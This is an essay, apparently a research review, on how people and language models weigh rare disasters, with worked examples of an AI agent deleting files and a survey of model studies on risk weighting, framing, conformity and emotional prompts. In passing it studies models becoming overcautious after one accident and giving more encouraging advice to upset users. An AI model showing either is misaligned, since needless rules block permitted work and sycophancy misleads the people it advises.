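A single accident can be good evidence of how something fails even when it is poor evidence of how often it fails. One crash may show that a bolt cracks in cold weather, and engineers can confirm this by testing other bolts, without needing a second crash. The resulting rule can be narrow, applying only to aircraft with that bolt. A rule based only on how terrible the crash was has no such limit.

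The surgeons whom Laverty and colleagues interviewed seem to make much the same distinction. One said that a bad outcome is no reason to change a decision that was right. Another, after an operation went wrong, went to watch how colleagues joined arteries, because the technique that had seemed to work clearly hadn't. Several valued the meetings where surgeons review deaths and complications together, as long as colleagues looked for what went wrong and not for someone to blame. These are surgeons' own accounts of their behavior, and one admitted considering changing a decision only because of what colleagues might think.

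Some cases are much harder to learn from in this way. When Ginzberg and colleagues interviewed 23 senior surgeons, the events that had stayed with them tended to be unexpected, seriously harmful and without a clear explanation. If nobody knows what caused an event, a rule can't target the cause, so the easiest response is to avoid the whole class of operations. People may therefore feel most driven to make a rule after the cases that give them the least information about what it should cover.

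March, Sproull and Tamuz recognised that near misses are ambiguous evidence. If two aircraft almost collide, one person may conclude that the system nearly failed and another that it worked. Careful study can show what brought the aircraft so close together, but judging how much the event should change an estimate of the danger requires knowing how many flights passed without a near miss.

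## How much weight should a rare disaster get, and do people who learn from experience give it?

In many experiments, people who learn about a risk by seeing outcomes one at a time act as if rare losses were rarer than they are. This contrasts with the evidence so far, which might suggest that most people who have just seen an accident would change their estimate of the danger too much.

### How far should one event move an estimate?

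Suppose an office believes that 1 in 10,000 of its AI agent's deletions is harmful, and then one of the next 200 does harm. The old belief puts the risk at 0.01%, while the new cases alone put it at 0.5%. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability, combines the two according to how much evidence lies behind each. A simple version treats the old belief as if it came from m earlier cases:

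new estimate = (m × old estimate + new harms) / (m + new cases).

If the old belief is worth 10,000 cases, the new estimate is (1 + 1) / 10,200, or about 0.02%. If the old belief was little more than a guess, worth perhaps 100 cases, the new estimate is (0.01 + 1) / 300, or about 0.34%. In the earlier file example, asking a person before every deletion was worthwhile if the chance of harm was above 0.1%. So the accident should make an office start asking only if its record is weak enough that the old belief is worth less than about 890 cases.

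After an accident, one colleague may call it a fluke while another demands a rule. They may disagree only about m, and they can partly settle that by checking the records. Ten thousand deletions by the same software in similar folders count almost in full, but deletions by an older version may count for much less. If the accident reveals a fault nobody knew about, most of the old record may be irrelevant, and the accident alone should then change the estimate a lot.

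The new cases have to include every deletion since the old estimate. If the office with the weak record counted only the 20 deletions on the afternoon of the accident, its estimate would rise to 0.84%. The estimate should also fall again if nothing else goes wrong. After another 710 harmless deletions, that office would return to 0.1%, so it could decide in advance when to reconsider its rule.

### Reading the odds or seeing the outcomes

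*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared two ways of learning about a risk. In the study, 100 students in Israel chose between gambles for small sums of money. Half read the odds. The others saw two buttons on a screen, and each click drew one outcome from the gamble behind that button. They could click as often as they liked, at no cost, before choosing which gamble to play for real.

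In one problem, the students could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is better on average if the chance of losing 32 is above 3/32, or about 9.4%, so here it was slightly better. Only 36% of the students who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by clicking.

Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. People who read the odds tend to choose as if a rare outcome were more likely than it is, while people who see the outcomes tend to choose as if it were less likely. Hertwig and colleagues thought this could explain why parents and doctors sometimes disagree about vaccines. A parent can read that about 1 in 14,000 children has a seizure after a particular vaccine. The doctor knows the same figure, but has vaccinated many children and probably never seen one have a seizure afterward.

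In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) analysed more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. On the measure closest to the original study's, the average description-experience gap was 9.7 percentage points. It was about 20 points when one option was certain and the other risky, and it almost disappeared when both were risky. When one option was certain, the gap was also larger for rarer outcomes. A precaution usually means accepting a small certain cost to avoid a risk, so the 20-point figure is probably more relevant to rules than the average.

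Language models can show a similar gap, though *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found it was modest in models trained to reason.

### Why rare losses seem even rarer

The largest cause of the gap is that people stop sampling too soon. In the studies that let people decide how much to sample, they typically drew 20 outcomes in total, and in 36% of cases at least one possible outcome never came up. The students in the 2004 experiment drew about seven times from each button. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss.

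The outcomes students happened to see made a large difference to their choices. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than its true odds predicted took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as predicted.

People may also give too much weight to the latest outcomes, which usually don't include a rare loss. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into an earlier and a later half. The later half predicted 75% of final choices and the earlier half only 59%. Wulff and colleagues found this pattern across many studies, but only where people could decide when to stop drawing. They suggest that people may stop once they have seen something that settles their choice. The last few outcomes would then predict the choice even if people remembered the earlier ones perfectly.

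Missing the rare outcome explains only part of the gap. When Wulff and colleagues looked only at cases where people had seen outcomes at close to their true rates, a gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data. The reason is unclear. Researchers have also estimated how much weight people give to the frequencies they see. Twelve analyses found too little weight on rare outcomes, and 14 found too much. People who learn from experience therefore choose as if rare events were less likely than they are, but they may not underweight the rare events they have seen.

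Losses can also have a delayed effect. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025), people chose 100 times between nothing and a gamble that usually won 1 point but lost 10 points one time in ten. The gamble lost slightly on average, yet people chose it 71% of the time. Right after a loss, 67% chose it again, compared with 78% after a win. They were most willing to gamble three rounds after a loss, then gradually grew warier, as if they thought another loss was due. There may have been as few as 25 people in this version, so the details are uncertain.

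### The few who see the accident

These results seem to conflict with the finding that doctors prescribed less warfarin after a patient bled. Small samples can produce both reactions, in different people. Suppose each file deletion has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and each of 100 offices deletes 200 files. About 82 offices will see no harm and, if they judge only by their own records, will estimate the risk as zero. The other 18 will see at least one harmful deletion and estimate the risk as 0.5% or more, at least five times too high.

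Every office's estimate is wrong, even though the average of them all is right. Most offices will take too little care, and nobody will hear much about them. The rules will come mainly from the 18 offices that had an accident. Anyone who studies rules written after disasters will therefore see a lot of overreaction, even if most people underreact to the same danger.

Accident reports also describe events that their readers did not experience, and may make them take seriously a risk they would otherwise have ignored. But in the experiments, people who read about a risk also read its exact probability, which an account of one accident rarely includes.

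### People remember the worst outcome

Madan, Ludvig and Spetch (2013) proposed in *Remembering the best and worst of times* that people remember the largest gains and losses especially well and therefore give them too much weight. Researchers can test this without rare events by using gambles with two equally likely outcomes, as Ludvig and Spetch (2011) did in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*. People who learned from experience took more risks to win points than to avoid losing them, the opposite of what people usually do when they read the odds. A stronger memory for extremes would explain this, because the gamble with gains can produce the best outcome in the experiment and the gamble with losses the worst.

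The effect persists after a delay. *People Consistently Overweight Extreme Outcomes in Risky Choices, Even after Long Delays* reports an experiment with 277 people, some of whom made their final choices up to seven days after learning about the options.

A disaster is both rare and extreme, so the two biases should work against each other. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023) tested the combination in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, with 250 students who chose repeatedly between pictures of doors. For one group, one door always lost 4 points, and another lost nothing nine times in ten and 40 points otherwise. Both doors lost the same amount on average, and 40 points was the worst loss in the game. By the second half, this group chose the risky door 79% of the time.

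A second group faced a rare bad outcome that was not extreme. One door always gave 36 points, while the other gave 40 points nine times in ten and otherwise nothing. These students chose the risky door 91% of the time. Making the rare outcome extreme therefore seems to have reduced risk-taking by about 12 percentage points, but most people still acted as if the loss were less likely than it was. After every choice they saw the results for both doors, so they had plenty of chances to learn how often the loss occurred.

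The comparison is between losses in one group and gains in the other, which might explain some of the difference. However, the reverse comparison, in which the rare outcome was the better one, also suggested that extreme outcomes get extra weight. A more serious limitation is that losing 40 points is not a disaster. Someone who has lost a patient or a year of work probably remembers it far more strongly, and these experiments can't show whether that stronger memory would outweigh the effect of rarity.

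### When one bad result ends the learning

*On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, by Fujikawa, uses the example of a cat that has sat on a hot stove and then avoids cold stoves too. The term "hot stove effect" comes from Denrell and March (2001), who showed in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that ordinary learning from success and failure is biased against risky and new options, even without fear or faulty memory.

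Suppose a new procedure saves 5 minutes each time, but one time in a hundred it also causes a mistake that takes 200 minutes to fix. On average, it saves 3 minutes per use. It seems sensible to keep using it as long as it has saved time overall.

1. If the first mistake comes within the first 39 uses, the total time saved becomes negative. The chance of this is about 32%.
2. The user then gives up the procedure and goes back to the old one.
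3. Having stopped, the user sees none of the successes that would have corrected the estimate. Someone whose first mistake came on the tenth use will go on believing that the risk is 10%.
4. A user who starts with a long run of luck has the opposite error and thinks the procedure is safer than it is. But that user carries on, and eventually sees enough mistakes to find out.

People therefore correct their estimates when they are too favourable but not when they are too harsh. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extended the argument to people who use an option less after a bad result but don't give it up. They still collect less evidence about it than about the options they like.

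In a study of a balloon-pumping game, for example, players whose first balloons burst early kept pumping less even after their luck changed, so they were less likely to discover how large some balloons could get (*Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience*). More recent outcomes weakened the effect of the bad start.

Denrell and March found that slower learning or less reliable memory makes people try risky and new options more often, but also makes them more likely to stick with options that really are bad. Doctors whose caution fades after a few weeks in effect give the treatment another chance. A permanent ban prevents that second chance for everyone it covers. Asking before each deletion is better in this respect because the person who answers can count how many deletions would have done harm. When two precautions work about equally well, an organisation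 has a reason to prefer the one that keeps producing evidence.

### Can it be sensible to think about disasters too often?

People who must decide quickly can imagine only a few of the things that might happen. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) argued in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that such people should imagine extreme outcomes more often than those outcomes occur.

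One of their examples is riding a motorcycle without a helmet. Suppose the chance of disaster is one in a million, and a disaster would be a loss a billion times as large as any other gain or loss at stake. The average loss from disaster is then about 1,000 times as large as anything else at stake, so the rider should wear a helmet. But if outcomes came to mind only as often as they happen, the rider would have to imagine almost 700,000 trips to have a 50% chance of thinking of the disaster even once.

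Importance sampling, a statistical method that also has uses in training AI, solves this problem by drawing important outcomes more often and then giving each one less weight. Let an outcome have probability p and utility u, which is how good or bad it is for the person deciding. Let E be the average utility of the action, and let q be how often the outcome comes to mind. If the person imagines s outcomes, the variance of their estimate, a measure of how erratic it is, is roughly

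(1/s) × the sum of p²(u − E)² / q over all outcomes.

The values of q have to add up to 1. Given that, the variance is smallest when q is proportional to

p × |u − E|,

so each outcome should come to mind in proportion to its probability times its distance from the average. The difficulty is that E is the number the rider is trying to work out. Lieder and colleagues suggest using the average from similar past decisions instead, or zero when there is nothing to go on. With zero in the helmet example, about 99.9% of the trips the rider imagines would end in disaster.

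The correction is to give each imagined outcome a weight proportional to p/q, and divide the weighted sum by the total of the weights. This works well for large samples but leaves a bias in small ones. To see why, take a shortcut that saves 1 minute 99 times in 100 and costs 50 minutes the other time (again, invented numbers). It saves 0.49 minutes on average. If E is set to zero, the bad outcome has a score of 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 and the good one 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so the bad outcome comes to mind 34% of the time instead of 1%. Each bad outcome gets a weight of 1/50 and each good one a weight of 1. Someone who imagines g good outcomes and b bad ones therefore estimates the saving as

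(g − b) / (g + b/50).

A person who imagines only one outcome has nothing to compare it with. The weight appears above and below the line and cancels out, so the estimate is either 1 or −50. These are the average estimates for different numbers of imagined outcomes:

| Outcomes imagined | Average estimate of minutes saved |
|---|---|
| 1 | −16.1 |
| 2 | −5.2 |
| 5 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| No limit | 0.49 |

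So even someone who makes the correction properly but imagines only a few outcomes will, on average, be too pessimistic about the shortcut. Lieder and colleagues accept this bias because an unbiased estimate from so few outcomes would usually miss the disaster. Someone who skips the correction gets an average of −16.1 however many outcomes they imagine. They count severity twice, because severe outcomes come to mind more often and they still add up the losses at full size.

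For a yes-or-no decision, Lieder and colleagues propose the simpler method of counting how many imagined outcomes favour each option. Here it selects the shortcut, because only 34% of the imagined outcomes are bad. If the bad outcome wasted 200 minutes, it would come to mind 67% of the time and the person would usually reject the shortcut. That would be the right choice, because the shortcut would then lose about a minute on average.

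To test the theory, they asked 100 people recruited online how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and excluded 22 who failed basic checks. Participants tended to overestimate an event's frequency more if the event seemed more extreme (a rank correlation of 0.46 across 37 events). They overestimated murder by a factor of 159, but slightly underestimated headaches. Murder is far rarer than headaches, though, and the 1978 study of causes of death found that people overestimate rare causes whether or not they are dramatic. Rarity may therefore explain part of the correlation.

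The theory gives a good reason for a disaster to come to mind quickly when someone is about to get on a motorcycle. It gives a committee much less reason to rely on what comes to mind, because the committee has weeks to write a rule and can look up how often the disaster happens.

### When is extra caution justified?

The break-even test can undervalue protection against some disasters even when people do the arithmetic correctly. The clearest case is a loss that permits no recovery. Suppose a firm grows by 10% in 99 years out of 100 but has a 1% chance each year of going bankrupt. Its average growth is still 8.9% a year, and by the break-even test, insurance against bankruptcy is worth at most 1% of its assets a year. But without insurance, the firm has only a 37% chance of surviving a century. If it paid 5% a year for insurance, it could still grow by 4.5% a year and never go bankrupt.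 An owner who cares about survival would be right to pay far more than 1%.

A permanent loss can also justify waiting. Suppose deleting an archive saves $10, but there is a 5% chance that someone will need it, in which case deleting it costs $100. Deleting it now is worth $5 on average. But if the office will know in a month whether anyone needs the archive, and keeping it until then costs $1, waiting is worth $8.50 on average. If the office will learn nothing in that month, waiting only adds the $1 cost.

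Past losses may be a poor guide when a few huge ones account for much of the total. Suppose an office loses 1 hour in 90% of accidents, 10 hours in 9%, 100 hours in 0.9% and 1,000 hours in 0.1%. The average loss is 3.7 hours. After ten accidents, there is a 90% chance that the office has seen neither of the two largest kinds, and without them the expected average is only 1.8 hours. The office would probably underestimate L, the size of the harm, by about half.

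A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than people may think. After 1,000 cases without harm, the risk per case could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To be equally confident that the risk is below a break-even point of 0.1%, an office would need about 3,000 cases without harm. When the possible loss is enormous, the break-even point may be so low that no office could realistically see enough cases to show that the risk is below it.

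These are strong arguments for extra caution in particular cases, and people can state them openly as a higher L, a range for p or an amount they would give up to survive. They don't justify judging every option by its worst outcome, because precautions can cause rare disasters too. A doctor who avoids warfarin because a patient might bleed to death leaves that patient at risk of a fatal stroke. Both outcomes are irreversible, so the doctor can't use a rule against irreversible harm to choose between them.

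The reinforced cockpit doors that airlines fitted after September 11 are another example. In 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the plane in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The reinforced door, meant to stop hijackers, kept the captain from getting back in. The doors may still have been the right choice, since they may have prevented worse attacks, but any assessment of them has to include the chance of such a crash.

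Worst-case reasoning is most convincing when the precaution's own worst case is clearly much milder than the disaster it is meant to prevent. Backing up a file before deleting it uses some storage space and is very unlikely to ruin anyone, so an office can reasonably do it without knowing the exact risk. Forbidding an agent to delete anything is harder to justify this way, because a full disk can also bring down a system that people depend on.

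## Do language models overweight rare and dreadful outcomes?

Language models learn from human writing, including frightening news stories, so they might give dramatic harms too much weight. When they learn from outcomes one at a time, they might instead treat rare losses as even rarer than they are, as people tend to. Researchers have tested models on gambles, reported feelings and judgments of risk, mostly in 2025 and 2026. The leading models trained to reason step by step usually choose the option that is better on average. Other models err in both directions, depending on how they receive the information. The results show little sign of dread, but none of the gambles involved a harm that was both very rare and very severe.

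### Does the model recognise the experiment?

Psychologists' experiments on people can be repeated on a language model, but the results are hard to interpret because the model's training text also describes those experiments and their results. A model that gives the typical human answer may have the human bias, or it may be reproducing a result from that text.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (September 2026) tried to separate these possibilities. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and the content was either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure. Most of the tests used gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download.

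One experiment concerned framing, which means describing the same options as gains or as losses. In the textbook version, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble during a disease outbreak. They pick the certain outcome more often when they read about gains than when they read about losses, by about 50 percentage points. These are the differences for gpt-oss-120B:

| | Textbook story | Invented story |
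|---|---|---|
| Prompt does not name the experiment | 2 points | 2 points |
| Prompt names the experiment | 62 points | 79 points |

The model appears to have almost no framing bias in the top row's test but a stronger bias than people in the bottom row's, so the conclusion depends on which test is run.

Conformity followed a similar pattern. In an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, people often agreed with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. gpt-oss-120B never agreed with the group when the prompt left the experiment unnamed, but did so 83% of the time when the prompt named it. In some of these answers, it stated the correct length before agreeing with the group.

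Naming the experiment may work as an instruction to behave like a typical participant, so these results don't prove that models recognise famous experiments without the label, and Bose didn't test whether they do. But there is some evidence of recall. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as cooperative, Llama 3.3 70B conformed 46% of the time on Asch's lines but only 4% on an equivalent task with invented symbols.

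Most of these results come from one model, with only one story for each version of the framing test. They are still a good reason to distrust any test that repeats the electric-shock experiment or the 1978 study of causes of death, since both are well known. A better test uses new content and doesn't mention psychology.

### Stated odds and lists of past outcomes

Ge and colleagues wrote new gambles that resembled textbook ones. In February 2026 they reported how 20 models chose when given either the odds or a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. The study used three pairs of gambles, each with a gain version and a loss version. In one pair, the model chose between a 10% chance of losing 7 and a 20% chance of losing 4. The first option is slightly better because its average loss is 0.7, compared with 0.8 for the second.

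GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are trained to reason, chose much like someone who always takes the gamble with the better average outcome, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. Conversational models, which answer more directly, had correlations below 0.5. People's correlation was only 0.14, probably because Ge and colleagues had picked gambles where people tend not to choose the better average.

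Seeing lists of outcomes instead of odds made only a modest difference to these leading reasoning models, as described earlier, but it greatly changed the choices of smaller reasoning models that anyone can download. Most conversational models also changed their answers depending on which option came first, even though the order has nothing to do with risk.

To estimate how much weight each model gave to small chances, Ge and colleagues fitted prospect theory with a weighting formula that depends only on γ:

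w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Here too, a γ below 1 gives small probabilities too much weight, and a γ above 1 gives them too little. The table shows their estimates of γ and the weight each implies for a 10% chance.

| | γ, stated odds | Weight of a 10% chance | γ, past outcomes | Weight of a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (reasoning) | 0.81 | 14% | 0.99 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.81 | 14% | 1.00 | 10% |
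| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 0.84 | 13% | 0.99 | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.80 | 14% | 0.98 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.82 | 14% | 0.72 | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.89 | 12% | 0.82 | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.17 | 0.7% | 0.74 | 16% |
| People | 0.79 | 15% | 0.92 | 12% |

Three pairs of gambles are too few to determine γ, so the fitted values are weak evidence that almost every model gives a stated 10% chance too much weight, about as much as people do. Two of the smaller reasoning models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think, made almost identical choices from stated odds, with a correlation of at least 0.98. Yet their fitted γ values were 0.82 and 1.16, which would mean that the first treats a 10% chance as 14% and the second treats it as 7%. Ge and colleagues advise caution about the fitted values. The reasoning models' choices are better evidence than γ, and those choices were close to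 ideal.

The right-hand columns are more interesting for the conversational models, because their choices departed from the average. But the figure for DeepSeek-Chat reflects only its choices about gains, since its choices about losses are random in the fitted model. That leaves GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the best candidates for overweighting an unlikely loss. The fit also suggests that they weighted large losses disproportionately, treating a loss of 5,000 as about 1.7 times as bad as a loss of 3,500, when it is only 1.4 times as large. However, the fitted model predicted their choices poorly, so this is weak evidence.

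The lowest probability in the study was 10%, a hundred times the break-even chance of harm in the earlier file example (0.1%). An error in weighting a 10% chance is therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat a 0.1% chance.

### A hundred rounds with feedback

An agent often has no list of possible outcomes before it starts. It acts, sees what happens and acts again. Horowitz and Plonsky tested this in March 2025 with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small 2024 models that are now old. The models faced the same 100 choices as people, each between getting nothing and taking a gamble that usually won 1 point but lost 10 points one time in ten. After every choice, they saw the results of both options. In one version, each model did 40 separate runs with the history presented as an ordinary conversation. In another, every prompt repeated the full record of past rounds.

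The models took this slightly unfavourable gamble in 74% to 90% of rounds, and people took it in 71%. So both behaved as if the rare loss were less likely than it was, the models slightly more than people.

This doesn't show that the models underweighted the chance of losing by much. The gamble breaks even when that chance is 1 in 11, or about 9.1%, and the true chance was 10%. A model that treated 10% as 9% would take the gamble every time. Skipping the gamble is the precaution here, so a model that gambles at 10% has an overweighting ratio below 0.91. This experiment can't show whether the ratio is 0.9 or 0.1.

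In the round after losing 10 points, the models very rarely chose the gamble, but one round later they chose it about as often as before the loss.

A second task with the signs reversed makes it unlikely that fear explains the sudden retreat after a loss. In this task, the gamble lost 1 point nine times in ten and otherwise won 10, so on average it was slightly better than nothing. The models mostly avoided it, rushed into it right after a rare win, and then dropped it again. Fear of losses can't explain why a model would rush towards a gamble. Both patterns fit a much simpler rule, which is to choose whichever option scored higher in the last round.

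Someone who followed this rule in the first task would gamble in about 90% of rounds, because the gamble pays more nine times out of ten. The rule matched 81% to 98% of the models' choices in that task, but only 67% of people's. It also explains why one loss had a large but brief effect, since the loss counted for almost everything until the next result replaced it.

One set of results fits a slightly different rule, which is to keep an option only after a positive payoff. A model following this rule switches to the gamble after choosing nothing, which yields 0, and switches back after most gambles, because the gamble usually yields −1. It would therefore gamble roughly half the time. In the second task, GPT-4o mini gambled 49% of the time when it saw the history as a conversation. The rule matched 92% of those choices and, like the other rule, uses only the last result.

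When every prompt contained the full record, the models could have worked out the average payoffs, but they mostly didn't. Newer models that reason before they answer may well do so. If an agent doesn't work out the averages, the timing of its notes matters, because a memory note written right after a loss would preserve a reaction that would otherwise have disappeared one round later.

### Reported feelings about losses

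If language models have any counterpart to dread, it might appear when they are asked how bad an outcome would feel. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, October 2026) reports such a test with ten models. The models rated how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Marks and Vollberg stress that the ratings are not evidence that models feel anything.

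When a model rated each amount in a separate prompt, the size of the amount made little difference to the rating. Marks and Vollberg described the ratings with a curve in which feeling is proportional to the amount raised to a power. A power of 1 would make a £12 loss 60 times as bad as a 20p loss. Across the nine models in the main test, the power was between 0.01 and 0.37. The models often rated even small sums close to the maximum.

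Two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated the amounts in other ways. The last column shows what the curve implies for losses or gains of £12 and 20p.

| How the model rated the amounts | Power | Strength of feeling, £12 compared with 20p |
|---|---|---|
| Each amount alone | about 0.16–0.20 | about 2 times |
| One at a time, with its earlier ratings in view | about 0.34–0.56 | 4–10 times |
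| All together in one prompt | 0.87–0.98 | 35–55 times |

The same model can rate a loss sixty times as large as only twice as bad when it sees each loss alone, but about fifty times as bad when it can compare them. This matters for L, the size of the harm in the break-even test. If a model reads a report of one accident and rates its seriousness from 1 to 10, the rating may hardly depend on the damage, which would give small harms too much weight compared with large ones. Asking the model to rate several accidents together might help, although Marks and Vollberg tested only sums of money.

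The models did not seem to treat losses as especially bad, either. Eight of the nine rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated the largest gains at the top of the scale but the largest losses only about halfway to the bottom. A model not yet trained to follow instructions showed the same pattern, which may therefore come from the text that models learn from. That text may favor gains because positive words are more common than negative ones in many languages.

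The models also chose between gambles and certain sums. Their strange ratings had little influence on these choices and did not reliably improve predictions of them. Loss aversion is the tendency to count a loss more heavily than an equal gain, and researchers express it as a ratio. A common estimate for people is about 2.25, which means losing £1 counts as much as winning £2.25. Estimates for the nine models ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. Five of them, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was better on average and at most 10% of the time when it was worse.

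When the gamble and the certain sum were equally good on average, most models preferred the certain sum, choosing the gamble only 11% to 38% of the time. In Bose's framing test, gpt-oss-120B also picked the certain option almost every time, for losses as well as gains, when the prompt didn't name the experiment. This caution doesn't lower the average payoff when the options are equally good. It would be a mistake only if a model gave up a clearly better average to get certainty, which the five models above rarely did.

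All the gambles had even odds and stakes of at most £12. Low loss aversion over a few pounds doesn't show how a model would weigh a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a company's data.

### Does an emotional prompt make a model more cautious?

Even if a model doesn't report much distress about losses, an emotional prompt might change its choices. In July 2026, Ho, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, using a card game called the Iowa Gambling Task. A player draws 100 times from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a draw but have penalties so large that they lose money overall. The other two pay $50 a draw and make money overall. To do well, a player has to learn from the penalties to stop choosing the $100 decks.

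Before the game, the model wrote a short scene that would make someone happy, sad, angry or anxious, without naming the emotion. The scene then stayed in the conversation. The main tests used four small models: GPT-oss-20b, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. On average, the emotions did not reliably change how well the models played.

Anger made play less cautious in some settings. When GPT-oss-20b had chosen badly in the first 20 rounds, it improved less in the next 20 if the scene was angry, as if the penalties counted for less. In a basic setup that showed past results, Qwen2.5-7B settled on one deck about 11 rounds earlier with an angry scene, while GPT-oss-20b settled later. With so many combinations of model and setup, some of these differences could be due to chance.

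The game could have tested dread more directly, because one of its two losing decks has frequent, smaller penalties and the other has rare, extreme ones. A model that overweights rare disasters should avoid the second deck more than the first. But the main score adds the two decks together, so it can't show whether any model did.

Emotion can also come from the user. In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, Shin, Han and colleagues (August 2026) reported how six commercial models responded to people who had already decided to take a risk. In one case, an office worker wanted to quit to write full time, with about 500 followers, $75 a month from writing and six months of savings. Some versions of the conversation gave only these facts. In others, with the same number of turns, the user also described burnout and desperation.

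Another model scored how strongly each reply encouraged the plan, from 0 to 100. The average rose from 18.6 without the emotion to 31.5 with it. The increase was statistically reliable in five of the six models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only Claude Opus 4.8 did not become more encouraging. When a second model scored the same replies, the increase was similar.

The facts gave no reason for the change, so emotion did distort the advice, but towards taking the risk. This is probably because models tend to agree with users, and these users wanted encouragement. If so, which way emotion pushes the advice should depend on what the upset person wants. A manager who has just lost a year of files and wants a total ban might get more support for the ban than a calm manager with the same facts. Shin and colleagues didn't test this, but it would be easy to test.

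### Do models overestimate dramatic dangers?

A model could choose well between gambles with known odds and still write bad rules because its estimates of real dangers are wrong. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers with ten large sources of data about the US population, covering subjects such as diabetes, drug use and arrests, and found that the models did poorly overall. But misjudging how common diabetes is at a given age does not necessarily show a bias towards dramatic outcomes.

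None of the studies described here compared models' estimates for dramatic and quiet causes of death, as researchers have done for people, or asked models to rate hazards for dread. Researchers who try this will face the problem Bose raised, because a model may have learned both the official death statistics and the famous 1978 result.

Some tests that sound relevant measure something else. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) has a group of tests for "salience", or how much something stands out, but they score whether a model changes its choice when two options swap places. GPT-4o mini did so in 30% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B in 56% and Qwen2.5-72B in 66%. These are serious errors, but they have nothing to do with vivid accidents, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not cover the availability heuristic.

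*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (October 2024) includes a test of availability. A model estimates how likely an outcome is, with or without a recent example of that outcome, and the test measures how far the estimate moves. This comes closer to measuring overweighting, but a recent example can be real evidence, so some increase may be justified. The test would need a correct answer to show whether the estimate moved too far.

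Bose's results suggest another way one report could distort an estimate. People's estimates often drift towards a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Such a number had no effect when gpt-oss-120B estimated real quantities it had some information about, but when it estimated invented quantities, it essentially repeated the number. As Bose points out, that may be reasonable when there is nothing else to go on. But an agent that meets a new kind of accident also has little else to go on, and might adopt whatever figure it finds in the accident report.

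Three studies compared models with people on particular risks, and their results point in different directions:

- In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), from May, five models rated cybersecurity risks lower than human participants did. The study describes this as underestimation, but the people may have been the ones who were wrong.
- *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from December, used models to simulate a panel of experts. Their estimates of probabilities were within 6% of those of human experts on average. The human estimates of risk rose steadily with the difficulty of the task in question, while the simulated ones sometimes fell.
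- According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), from November, models gave an average probability of 10.2%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human experts disagree much more.

An AI catastrophe is among the most dreaded outcomes, and most models named loss of control over AI as its main cause. But nobody knows the true probability, so the answers can't show whether models overestimate it. The models may agree closely just because they learned from similar text.

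Language models can overstate how common "rare" side effects are. European guidance for drug labels reserves the word for side effects that occur in at most 1 in 1,000 people. In a January 2026 study described by Vanderbilt Health, Nicholas Jackson and Jessica Ancker put patients' questions to four older models: ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When these models gave a number for "rare", it was up to 4% on average, forty times the official limit. A patient who relied on that number to understand a label could greatly overestimate the risk.

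The models exaggerated milder words too, taking "common" to mean up to 36% when the guidance says 10%, so the error isn't specific to frightening risks. But they gave a number less often when the question sounded anxious or the condition was severe. People also pay less attention to probability when an outcome upsets them.

### Which models overweight, and when?

There is only weak evidence that language models overweight a possible loss, and the best of it comes from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reading lists of past outcomes. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash underweight a possible loss when they learn from feedback one round at a time, with the latest result outweighing everything before it. Leading reasoning models mostly choose the option with the better average outcome when they have the odds or a list of outcomes. An agent that can count its past cases and the accidents among them,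 and reasons about them, therefore has a good chance of weighing a modest risk sensibly.

It is much less clear what happens when the agent has only a description of one terrible accident and must estimate p and L itself. Models know population statistics poorly, and their ratings of a single loss barely reflect its size. Neither weakness consistently makes models too cautious, so a model could write a rule that is too strict after one accident and too lax after another.

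## How do AI agents turn experience into rules, and do stories of harm make those rules too broad?

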